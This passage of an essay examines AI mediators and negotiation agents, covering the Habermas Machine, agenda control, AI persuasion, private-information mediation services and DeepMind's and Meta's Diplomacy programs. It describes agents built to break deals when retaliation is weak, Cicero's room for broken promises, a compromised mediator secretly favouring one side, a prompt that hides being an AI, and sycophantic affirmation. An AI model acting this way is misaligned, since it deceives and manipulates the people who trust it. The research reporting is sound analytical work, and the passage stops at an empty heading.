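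Google DeepMind researchers have since worked on mediators that take part in live conversation, and so influence a group without putting anything to a vote. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, built a facilitator for text chats among three people, who had to discuss a policy, divide real money or agree on a charity. A language model wrote and revised a list of rules for the facilitator after studying 432 earlier conversations. In 462 new ones, this facilitator did about as well as hand-written prompts had, with 24.7% fewer interventions and less friction in the group. The two approaches were tested in separate studies, one after the other, so other differences may have contributed.

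### Take it or leave it

A party who can refuse a proposal may still get a poor deal. In the trade table, B would accept 1 X for 3 Y from a mediator that favoured A, because a gain of 80 is better than nothing. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains how the same thing happens in public spending. Suppose a town's officials want the largest possible budget, and voters can only accept or reject their figure. The voter in the middle would like $10 million and dislikes a budget more the further it is above or below that. If voters reject the figure, the budget falls to $6 million.

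The middle voter will accept anything up to $14 million, because that is as far from their preferred $10 million as the $6 million fallback is. The officials therefore propose just under $14 million, and it passes. If rejection meant a budget of $2 million, they could get almost $18 million. The worse the fallback, the more the proposer can take, even though every voter is free to vote no. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) also consider officials who are unsure who will turn out or who can exploit a series of elections.

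The Habermas Machine already has the predictions that such a proposer needs. Suppose its smaller model predicts that five members would rate draft J at 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and draft K at 7, 6, 5, 5 and 2, where 4 is neutral. Three of the five prefer J, so J wins. If someone changed the selection rule to pick the first member's favourite among the drafts that most members would endorse, the machine would show K, and four of the five would agree with it. The members rank several statements themselves, but the altered rule would also have selected all of those statements.

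This change needs no retraining, so the machine fails the test of change as well as the test of knowledge. The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues presents the voting rule as a "transparent lever" that designers could use, for example, to amplify minority voices, but a government that ran the machine could also use it to amplify its own voice.

### A sequence of votes

Several votes can be worse than one if the same person chooses every proposal. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that majority voting over policies with several dimensions is usually unstable. Unless some policy can at least tie with every other in a majority vote, a majority always prefers some alternative to the current policy, and a series of such votes can lead to almost any policy.

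Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 by majority vote, and A chooses what they vote on. Each votes for a proposal if it gives them more than they have now.

| Vote | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting division | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First proposal | 45 | 50 | 5 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 90 | 0 | 10 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 98 | 1 | 1 | A and B |

Every proposal passes two to one, and B and C end up with 1 each. McKelvey proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that, under fairly weak assumptions about preferences, whoever sets the agenda can even lead a group to an outcome that is worse for some members than an available alternative and better for nobody.

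The trick works only under majority rule and with voters who look just one vote ahead. If B had seen where the first proposal led, B would have voted against it. If everyone had a veto, C would have refused the first proposal, which left C 29 worse off. A mediator between two parties who must both consent therefore can't lead them through McKelvey's chain, though it can still make the kind of offer that Romer and Rosenthal describe.

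The Habermas Machine gives no member a veto, so a statement can win even if some members dislike it. Each round of revision starts from the last winner. Two rounds are too few to lead a group very far, and in the trials the second round moved towards the minority. But the follow-up mentions that the process could continue for more rounds, and the smaller model's predictions would give a chairperson the information needed to choose the next proposal.

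This power has limits. If people disagree only about one number, such as the retirement age, the middle voter's choice usually beats every other and the chain never starts. A statement of more than 100 words covers more than one issue, so it doesn't have this protection. Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) offers one answer, which is to vote on one issue at a time. Even without such rules, it is much easier to lead a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, as Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control*. They expect the results of plausible agendas to lie near the middle.

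The most effective control over a group's decision may come before any vote. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a club that had to choose a fleet by majority vote. Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. By the time the club met, preliminary discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. The Habermas Machine narrows the options in seconds, and group members never see the losing drafts.

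### The wording as a second channel

A mediator can also change what people want. It might describe a proposal so persuasively that B accepts a trade it would otherwise have refused, or put the arguments for one side first. Choosing a proposal and choosing how to describe it are separate powers, and a rule that limits one may not limit the other.

Current AI systems are very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 text conversations in which a person or an AI tried to change someone's mind. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions on policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for professional fundraisers.

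The AI's advantage depended on how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

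A group statement from the Habermas Machine is much less than this, a single text of about 126 words. Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024), a repost of press coverage, quotes Michael Henry Tessler as saying that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator". A limit on length would probably remove most of the AI's advantage over skilled people. But a length-limited AI that persuades as well as a champion debater could still do harm, especially in the private conversations where mediators build rapport. The follow-up to the Habermas Machine warns that one-on-one coaching of this kind adds a risk of manipulation.

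Persuasion fades, but that doesn't help much either. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A party that signs an agreement an hour after the conversation will have forgotten the arguments long before it can get out of it.

The Habermas Machine changed people's opinions without being instructed to. On two-thirds of questions, participants said afterwards that the group's final statement expressed their view better than the one they had written themselves. In the citizens' assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant link between the side a statement leaned towards and the direction people moved, but the estimate was positive and the test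 used only about 125 discussions, so it can't rule out a modest effect. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when human mediators wrote the winning statement, which suggests that the private format contributes to it.

A drafting model may also be biased itself. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found systematic bias in several families of language models when they drafted or improved texts on contested topics. It also found that a feature on the social network X, which uses the Grok model to explain posts, favoured the pro-life side when explaining posts about abortion. The researchers traced this to one component of a prompt that X supplies and users had no way to vote on.

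Participants can also introduce false claims. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. The statement would then present one person's false claim to everyone as the group's view.

### Safeguards

Suppose a mediator that favours A must show two trades, both of which leave both parties better off, and B chooses between them. The mediator can no longer get A's best deal, 1 X for 3 Y, because B prefers every other trade in the table. The best it can do for A is to pair that deal with 2 X for 3 Y, which B will choose. A gains 75 and B gains 175, so even a biased mediator reaches the Nash bargaining solution. That is partly a coincidence of these numbers, but a second genuine option always limits how badly the chooser can do.

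The second option has to be one that A would accept, though. The mediator could instead add a trade of 3 X for 2 Y. B would gain 275 from this, but A would lose 25 and refuse, leaving B with the original offer. Under information separation, B couldn't tell that the trade was never available. And if A chose between the options, adding a second would make no difference.

**Counter-proposals.** If voters in the budget example could amend the officials' figure, a majority would lower it to $10 million. Members of a Habermas Machine group can similarly influence the draft by criticizing it. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check that people weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and compare revisions that used them with statements that ignored them. These people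 also ranked the revisions higher. But members can only ask for changes, and the machine that wrote the first draft decides what to do about their criticisms.

Letting the parties write their own counter-proposals would shift more power to them, but it has drawbacks. In Erdogan and colleagues' markets, traders used their knowledge of each other to make counteroffers that reduced the total gains. The last proposer also gains the advantage that the mediator had. If B knew A's values and could make a final offer, it would ask for 3 X in exchange for 3 Y and leave A with 30.

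**Competing drafters.** Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where each user has an AI agent that learns the user's views in an interview. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The researchers worried that agents would write to win instead of to represent their users. They compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations, and language-model judges found its statements the most representative. The evidence is thin, because the site's statements beat a simple baseline 62% of the time according to one judge and 93% according to the other, and no human users judged them.

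Having many drafters doesn't guarantee many points of view. In one deliberation on the site, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike. If all the drafters lean the same way, the winning draft will too. The Schulze method at least ignores near copies, so a drafter can't win by submitting many versions of one statement.

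Tessler and colleagues have published their data and a version of the Habermas Machine's code. Anyone who knows the voting rule and has the drafts and predicted rankings can rerun the election and check the winner. This would expose the switch from J to K, but not a drafting model that wrote 16 statements with the same slant, or a smaller model that predicted some people's rankings badly. The follow-up warns that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The rules in Liu and colleagues' facilitator are easier to inspect because they are in plain language and the researchers left the underlying model unchanged. But anyone who can edit the rules can change how the facilitator behaves, and readers still have to trust the model to follow them.

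The follow-up suggests showing participants the machine's predictions so that they can correct mistakes. This would be valuable if people used it, but on Habermolt, where users can edit anything their agent has written for them, only 8 of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Each person should also see only their own predicted rankings, because a member who saw everyone's would learn what the others were willing to accept.

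## Services that keep each side's information from the other

In a dispute over a refund or a share of a business, a side that knows what the other would accept can negotiate a better deal. Several mediation services therefore ask each side for its terms in private and show the other side only a proposal.

### Private terms, joint proposals

The simplest design looks for overlap between the settlements each side would accept. In October 2026, the Denver company Resolution.inc (2026) launched a platform on which a business and its customer each state the settlements they could accept. If the customer would take a refund of $300 or more and the business would pay up to $400, the platform can propose an amount in between. A settlement is final only when both sides accept it, and either side can call in a human mediator.

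The only performance figures come from the company itself. Mediators at its parent, Levelheaded, have handled more than 3,000 cases since 2023 and resolved 81% of those that reached a mediation outcome. That rate presumably excludes cases that one side abandoned. Both figures mostly reflect the work of human mediators. The software's main result so far is that more than half of the agreements at one property management firm now close without a human mediator.

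Negotiation software is much older than language models. The Canadian engineer Ernest Thiessen invented the Smartsettle negotiation systems and has worked in the field for over three decades. His recent work, including *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations*, applies consensus-seeking software to disputes with many parties, such as the dispute over who should cut emissions.

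Mediator.ai, which went online in April 2026, tries to compute the Nash bargaining solution for ordinary disputes. Its developer, who posts on Hacker News as "sanity", got the idea while negotiating a prenuptial agreement. The Nash solution needs a utility function from each party, a rule that scores any set of terms by how much that party would like it, and even experts struggle to write one for a complicated deal. *Show HN* (sanity, 2026) explains that language models are bad at producing these scores directly but good at comparing two options, and that the comparisons can be turned into estimates of the scores.

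The service works in three steps:

1. A language model interviews one party about what it wants, and that party invites the other to do the same.
2. The program uses the model's comparisons to estimate how much each party would like a given draft agreement.
3. A genetic algorithm looks for a draft that all parties are likely to accept. An algorithm of this kind scores a pool of drafts, discards the worst, mixes and alters the rest, and repeats.

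Plain comparisons only rank the options, while the Nash product depends on how far apart they are in value. The textbook way to measure that distance is to compare options with gambles. If A finds a draft as good as a 40% chance of its favourite deal and a 60% chance of no deal, the draft is worth 0.4 to A, on a scale where no deal is 0 and the favourite is 1. With any method, the language model answers on A's behalf, so its mistakes about A affect the settlement. The launch post reports no results from real disputes.

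### Preparing each party alone

The system in Bergen and Kraus's *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) separates the parties more strictly. It handles only the private preparation that a mediator does with each party before the parties meet. Mediators often skip this step. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive talks before the first session in civil cases and 61% did so in family cases.

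The system consists of four copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with different instructions. One predicts from the conversation what the person wants and how they feel. Another conducts the conversation and is told to ask questions and not to suggest outcomes. A third checks each message before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator who will run the meeting. None of them has any information about the other parties.

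In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent 8 to 10 minutes with the AI, and 18 spent the same time with a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professional.

But the AI agreed with people too much. It affirmed what they had told it in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. After talking to the AI, people rated the three issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (by 0.36). This could make mediation harder, because the parties need to give something up. In a second study with 22 students, new instructions reduced the rate of affirmation to 16.8%, but the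 rise in trust was not statistically significant. Nobody in either study negotiated afterward, so the effect on agreements is unknown.

Bergen and Kraus acknowledge that a system that hears only one party can't find trade-offs between that party and the others. Mediators that follow the whole dispute can suggest such trade-offs. In the experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, AI mediators did so in 38% of their opportunities to send a message, compared with 7% for human mediators, and they were better than humans at finding joint gains when large ones were available. The gap in suggestions may partly reflect how much the AI put into each message, since an average AI message fitted three of the categories that the researchers looked for and an average human message fitted one.

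### What the other side's values are worth

Commenters on sanity's post disagreed about whether Mediator.ai would reward exaggeration. One predicted that the more demanding person would get more. Another replied that exaggerating wouldn't work, because the Nash bargaining solution ignores units.

The reply is correct about units, but a party can also lie about proportions. In the trade from the first section, A values a unit of X at 45 and a unit of Y at 55. Suppose A instead reports values of 60 and 40 to a Nash mediator, while B honestly reports 95 and 5.

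| A gives, for | A's true gain | A's gain as reported | B's gain | Product the mediator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | −60 | 270 | not allowed |
| 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 0 | 175 | 0 |
| 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 60 | 80 | 4,800 |
| 1 X for 2 Y | 65 | 20 | 85 | 1,700 |

The other two trades also look like losses for A. The mediator therefore proposes 1 X for 3 Y instead of 2 X for 3 Y, which leaves A 45 better off and B 95 worse off. A could get the same result by reporting its values honestly and inventing an outside offer worth 50 more than the goods it holds.

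A can lie safely only if it knows how much B wants X. The B in the table is eager for X, but a lukewarm B might value X at 55 and Y at 45. With honest reports, the mediator would propose 3 X for 3 Y, and each party would gain 30. If A claims to value X at 60 and Y at 40, it appears to want more than three Ys for every two Xs, which the lukewarm B won't accept. The mediator finds no deal, and A loses the 30 it would have gained. A milder lie doesn't help, because A has to claim that X is worth at least 52 to get the better deal from the eager B, and any claim above 50 rules out a deal with the lukewarm one.

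Separation makes this lie a gamble, but the gamble may still be worth taking. If A thinks that B is eager with probability *p*, lying changes A's average gain by

$$45p - 30(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. At even odds, A averages 52.5 by being honest and 60 by lying. If A could find out which B it faced, it would lie only to the eager one and average 75. So at even odds the withheld model is worth 15 to A.

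At those odds, separation doesn't protect B either, because A lies anyway. The eager B still gets 80 instead of 175, and the lukewarm B gets nothing instead of 30. Separation protects the eager B only if A thinks lukewarm partners are common enough that lying would lower A's expected payoff.

B can lie too. If B knows A's values, it can claim to value X at 58 and Y at 42, and the mediator will propose B's favourite deal, 3 X for 3 Y. The table below shows the true gains when both parties know each other's values, with A's gain first in each cell.

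| | B is honest | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 75, 175 | 30, 270 |
| A lies | 120, 80 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as the game of Chicken. Each party does best by lying while the other is honest, but if both lie, the mediator finds no deal and they lose a combined gain of 250. Something similar happened in Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, where traders who knew each other's exact values often priced themselves out of good deals.

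### The price of having to ask

Even with perfect separation, some deals that would benefit both sides fail because sellers overstate their costs and buyers understate their values. Suppose a seller's cost *c* and a buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each party knows only its own. Each submits a private figure, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two, as they might on a platform that looks for overlap.

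A buyer who bids a little less pays less when there is a sale but loses some sales. If the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, the buyer's best bid is

$$b = \frac{2v}{3} + \frac{1}{12}$$

and the seller's formula is in turn the best response to this one. A buyer with a value of 0.9 therefore bids 0.68, and a seller with a cost of 0.7 asks for 0.72. They don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.8. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

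To find what this costs, let *d* be the difference between the value and the cost. A positive difference of *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the expected gain would be

$$\int_0^1 d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{1}{6}$$

if every worthwhile sale went through. With shading it is

$$\int_{1/4}^1 d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{9}{64}$$

That is about 16% less. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones that would have gained them least.

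No cleverer rule would do better in this case. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' values are private, no rule can bring about every worthwhile sale, make honesty each side's best strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part and need no outside money. *Positive Sum microstructure design is the last bottleneck*, an essay on market design, restates the theorem as a warning against anyone who claims to offer a perfect mechanism for free. The essay proposes an auction with many traders in each batch, which would not help a divorcing couple.

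An outside subsidy would solve the problem. The mediator could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost, *c*, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, *v*. Neither could then improve its own price by lying, so both would report honestly and every worthwhile sale would happen. But on each sale the mediator would lose *v* − *c*, the entire gain from trade.

Showing the parties each other's values wouldn't reliably solve this problem, since it might lead to the lying described above. For a simple sale, losing 16% of the gains seems acceptable in exchange for privacy.

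### How long the secret lasts

The mediator's proposals reveal part of the information it holds. If A reports its values honestly and knows that the mediator maximises the Nash product, A can infer roughly how much B values X from the proposal. With values that add up to 100, the mediator proposes 2 X for 3 Y if B values X at more than about 69, and 3 X for 3 Y if B values X at between 50 and 69. After one honest round, A therefore knows whether it is dealing with the eager B or the lukewarm one, and can lie without risk the next time they trade.

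A would learn the same thing before anyone had signed if the service let it change its answers and see a new proposal. The mediator could add randomness to its proposals, as Hörner and colleagues' peacemaker does. Keeping the rule secret would make the inference harder, but then nobody could check that the mediator was following it.

Direct offers reveal even more. If B refuses an offer of 1 X for 2 Y, it must value X at 67 or less, unless it is bluffing. Someone who keeps making offers can learn a little more about B's values each time.

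Studies disagree about how well language models infer an opponent's position and adapt to it. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with people and found that the people did this, while the models fixed on extreme points of the range of possible agreements. More capable models did not improve on this. More recent models seem to learn more from talking, as the GPT-5.1 traders did in Erdogan and colleagues' longer conversations.

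The prediction module in Bergen and Kraus's system estimated the students' preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for professional mediators, and its estimates improved as the conversation went on. The system used GPT-4o, which was already an old model by 2026. The study was small, and a guarded opponent would be harder to read than these students, who had no reason to hide anything from a mediator. But parties in a real dispute have often exchanged months of emails, and either of them could give those to a language model and ask what the other side would settle for. A service that keeps each side's information separate can't prevent this, because both parties already have the emails.

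### Who can read what the mediator knows

The mediator needs more protection than either party because it holds models of both sides' preferences. A small change would make Mediator.ai work only for A, since its genetic algorithm could score drafts by A's estimated utility and discard those B was likely to refuse. The overlap platform holds less information, but in the refund example it could still choose $300 every time or $400 every time, and neither party would know the range of amounts both would have accepted.

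The company that runs the service could do this, as could a dishonest employee, a hacker, or someone who plants instructions in what the mediator reads. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could do it without outside help. The more disputes pass through one mediator, the more an attacker stands to gain from compromising it.

Bergen and Kraus's system lacks the information to play one party off against another, because each conversation is separate. But the report it writes for the human mediator covers the person's interests and "emotional themes", which would be at least as useful to the other side as to the mediator. Bergen and Kraus plan to run the system for every party to a dispute and give all the reports to one mediator. They also warn that relying too much on a report could misrepresent a party's interests.

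People may also not know that they are confiding in an AI. The conversation prompt tells the model to introduce itself as the person's mediator and not to mention being an AI unless asked directly. That may help with rapport, but a service that will store someone's bargaining limits should tell them it is an AI.

Special hardware can reduce the number of people the parties have to trust. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation, so that even the computer's owner can't read the data inside, and it lets outsiders verify which program is running. This would stop a curious employee from reading the parties' information. It wouldn't make the program fair, because a mediator instructed to favour A could run in the same isolation. Running each case through a second, older model and investigating any large difference between the proposals could help detect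 such bias, provided the two models didn't share a fault.

Designers could also tell the mediator less. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a method in which each party reveals only the direction in which it would most like to move from the current draft, not how strongly it feels. If a tenant mainly wants lower rent and the landlord mainly wants a longer lease, the mediator can move the draft a little towards both and ask again. If the parties' preferences meet certain mathematical conditions, the method provably ends at a draft that no small change would improve for everyone.

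How much this hides depends on the dispute. In the trade between A and B it would hide almost nothing, because B's favourite direction, 19 parts X to one part Y, gives B's values in proportion, which is enough to rebuild B's column of the trade table. If B's feelings change as the draft changes, as with a tenant who minds the third rent increase much more than the first, the mediator can't tell in advance how far B will go. To exploit this B, a mediator would have to keep pushing until B walked out.

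## Diplomacy programs that make deals and break them

A small change to Mediator.ai's scoring could make it work for only one of its users. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind made several changes of this kind to programs that bargain in the board game Diplomacy (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). They started with programs that look for deals that help both partners, then built versions that break the deals, versions that punish whoever breaks them, and one that waits for a good moment to betray its partners. They counted how often each version won.

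Each program plays to win, and the programs negotiate without a mediator. But they choose their deals with the Nash bargaining solution, which makes them a good test of how different settlement search is from adversarial search.

### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe as it was just before the First World War. Some provinces contain supply centres, and a player wins by controlling most of these centres. Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The rules allow them to break promises, and until the reveal nobody knows whether a partner has kept one.

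Players need partners because units of equal strength block each other. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris and neither gets in. If a second Red unit in Picardy supports the first, Red takes Paris. A unit can also support another player's unit, and much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

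### Finding a deal with two networks

Kramár and colleagues began with existing programs for a silent version of Diplomacy, in which players can't talk. These programs use two neural networks. From the board position, the policy network gives the probability of each move a player might make, and the value network estimates every player's chance of winning. Both had been trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The researchers did not train them further for the new experiments.

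The seven players' orders can combine in at least $10^{21}$ ways in a turn, far too many to check. The silent program therefore works from samples:

1. It draws some candidate moves for itself from the policy network.
2. It draws many guesses at what the other six players will do, also from the policy network.
3. It works out the board that would result from each candidate and each guess.
4. It asks the value network for its own chance of winning on each of those boards, averages the answers for each candidate, and plays the best one.

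To let these programs negotiate, the researchers added contracts that cover the next turn. A contract lists the moves that each partner may make. The program represents it by setting the probability of every forbidden move to zero in the policy network's output, then scaling up the rest.

The programs used two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither partner may attack the other's units or enter its supply centres, and the contract takes effect if both propose it. The program simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that gives it a better chance of winning. The second kind of contract specifies what every unit of both partners will do. Each player may propose one such contract to each of the other six, then chooses one from all those it has proposed or received. A contract takes effect only if both partners choose it.

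The Nash bargaining solution comes in with the second kind. The program samples promising moves for itself and its partner, pairs them up, and scores each pair by the product of the two partners' gains over having no deal. Suppose that the value network gives these figures for Red and Green:

| What happens next turn | Red's chance of winning | Green's chance of winning | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
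| No deal | 15% | 15% | |
| Deal 1 | 20% | 20% | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Deal 2 | 23% | 17% | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Deal 1, but Red breaks it | 26% | 8% | |

Red proposes deal 1, although deal 2 would be better for Red.

In a game with seven players, Red could make a deal with Blue instead, so "no deal" is too simple a disagreement point. The program therefore also simulates the other negotiations and raises each player's disagreement value to what that player could get elsewhere. If Red could reach 19% with Blue, the products become 1 × 5 = 5 for deal 1 and 4 × 2 = 8 for deal 2, and the program switches to deal 2.

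Rival offers also discourage greed, because a player who proposes a lopsided contract will probably lose the partner to someone with a better offer. Two parties who depend on one mediator for every proposal lack that protection.

The negotiating programs, called Baseline Negotiators, won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones with full contracts, and 56% more often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of other players who could negotiate. All of it came at the expense of the silent players, because the seven players' chances of winning add up to 100% and a deal that raises two of them must lower some of the others. The Nash solution takes only the two partners' interests into account.

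### Breaking the deal

Baseline Negotiators are honest because the program deletes from their options any move that would break a contract. It also deletes such moves when it predicts the partner's moves, since it assumes that the partner is honest too.

A Simple Deviator makes deals in the same way and then plays as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator is more dangerous. It assumes its partner will keep the deal and searches for its own best reply, including moves the deal forbids. If the best move that breaks the deal has a higher value than the best move that keeps it, the program breaks the deal. In the table, Red would get 20% by keeping deal 1 and 26% by breaking it, so it attacks Green.

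Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators, with no further training. Both use the same policy network, value network and sampling procedure, and the researchers only changed whose moves the contract restricts. A signed contract even helps the Deviator, because it makes the other player's next move easier to predict.

| Program | Its own options | What it expects of a partner | What it maximises |
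|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | moves the contract allows | keeps the contract | its own chance of winning |
| Simple Deviator | all moves | plays as if there were no contract | its own chance of winning |
| Conditional Deviator | all moves | keeps the contract | its own chance of winning |
| Sanctioning Agent, after a betrayal | moves its contracts allow | keeps the contract | its own chance minus α times the deviator's |

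### Punishing the deviator

The researchers tried two defences. One, the Binary Negotiator, stops dealing with any player that has broken a contract with it, for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some line-ups reversed it.

A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the deviator lose. If *i* is the agent and *j* the deviator, it ranks its moves by

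$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where *V* is the chance of winning on the resulting board and α sets how much it cares about revenge. The researchers used α = 1.

Suppose Red has broken deal 1 and Green now has two good moves. The first would leave Green at 10% and Red at 24%. The second would leave Green at 8% and Red at 15%. A program that considered only its own percentage would choose the first. With α = 1, the scores are −14 and −7, so Green chooses the second, giving up 2 percentage points to lower Red by 9. Green would make the same choice with any α above about 0.22. Red ends up where it would have been with no deal, which it didn't predict because a Conditional Deviator looks only one turn ahead.

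This change also needed no training. The value network already estimates every player's chance of winning, and the program already used its partner's chance to compute the Nash product. The program looks for a settlement when it multiplies its own gain by its partner's, and for ways to harm the partner when it subtracts the partner's chance of winning from its own. With α = 1, Green maximises the difference between its own value and Red's, which is also what the parties compete over in Kalai and Kalai's zero-sum game.

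When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. The Sanctioning Agents always kept their own contracts, and they behaved just like Baseline Negotiators as long as everyone else was honest.

A mediator that enforced its settlements by sanctions would have to work out which moves would most harm a player who broke one. It would therefore fail the test of knowledge, as a mediator that computes the coco value does.

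### Waiting for the right turn

A Conditional Deviator betrays its partner for even the smallest gain, which makes it easy to punish early. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which plays honestly until the immediate gain from breaking a contract is above one threshold while the other players' power to retaliate is below another. From then on it plays as a Conditional Deviator.

The second quantity is the smaller of two chances of winning. One is the chance of the deviator's strongest contract partner, because a weak partner can't do much harm. The other is the combined chance of everyone except the deviator and that partner. If that combined chance is low, the partner is already the deviator's main rival and would be trying to hold it back anyway.

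Both quantities come from the frozen networks, so only the two thresholds were left to learn. The researchers found them by trying a grid of values, playing more than 40,000 games per setting against six Sanctioning Agents.

With peace contracts, the best Learned Deviator honoured 99.8% of its agreements. In the games where it broke one, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101. It won 53.1% of those games, though it chose to break agreements in games where it was already doing well. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent. If every game has one winner, that is about a 14.5% chance of winning instead of 14.3%. With full contracts, it honoured 99.7% of contracts and its advantage was 1.0%.

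Kramár and colleagues read this as evidence that sanctions make communication almost entirely truthful, and it is. It also shows that judging a mediator by its record can be misleading. An inspector who checked a thousand of the Learned Deviator's contracts would find about two broken ones and might conclude that the program was honest, but its rule is to betray a partner as soon as it gains enough by doing so and the others are too weak to respond. Human Diplomacy players sometimes follow the same strategy, and the researchers suggest that the game's design encourages it, because betrayal is advantageous when the victim can no longer retaliate. A mediator might be in that position near the end of a long negotiation, when one party has no time left to start again.

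The honesty may also not last. Imposing sanctions leaves an agent worse off, so an agent that kept learning would have reason to stop imposing them or to start breaking contracts itself. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to stable. They suggest that repeated games, reputations or something like a court might also be necessary.

### Cicero's promises

Kramár's programs exchange contracts in a fixed format. Cicero, which Meta built in the same year, negotiates with people in English (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). It played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

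Cicero's objective is to win. Its designers restricted how it pursues that objective by keeping its play close to human play and trying to make its messages match its plans.

They had a practical reason for the first restriction. Programs that learn only by playing against themselves can become unbeatable in two-player games, but Meta's researchers had found that such a program did badly at Diplomacy with several people, because it didn't behave as human allies expected. Cicero therefore predicts each player *i* by assuming that the player maximises

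$$u_i - \lambda \, D(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

Here *u* is the player's expected result, π is how the player chooses moves, τ is how people have chosen moves in similar positions after similar conversations, and *D* measures how far π is from τ. A large λ keeps the prediction close to the human record, while a small one gives a player who cares only about the result. Cicero also applied this penalty when it trained by playing against itself. The restriction makes Cicero easier to work with, but Cicero can still betray other players, since human Diplomacy players do so too.

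The second restriction applies to the language model that writes the messages, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on nearly 13 million messages from human games, each labelled with the moves it seemed to imply. Another model, trained only on situations in which players didn't appear to be lying, produced the labels. During a game, the planner gives the language model the move that Cicero intends to make this turn and a move it would like the recipient to make, and the language model writes a message that fits both. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using Cicero's real intention maximises its honesty, and describe the result as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talks to.

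Several parts of Cicero's design leave room for broken promises. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so a promise that was honest when sent can soon become false. A filter removes messages that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as one telling a player which territory Cicero is about to attack, so its victims get no warning. When Cicero asks a message's recipient to make a move, it picks whichever of their likely moves is best for Cicero.

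When Cicero chooses its final move, it adds a bonus for consistency with the conversation, equal to 0.003 times the logarithm of how likely a person would be to make that move after those messages. Suppose a person who had said the same things would keep the promise 50% of the time and make a particular treacherous move 0.5% of the time. The bonus for keeping the promise is then larger by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. If Cicero measures results as a share of the final score, it will break the promise for a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. The researchers set the 0.003 weight lower than the one used to predict other players, to give Cicero more freedom to depart from what a person would do.

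### What the transcripts show

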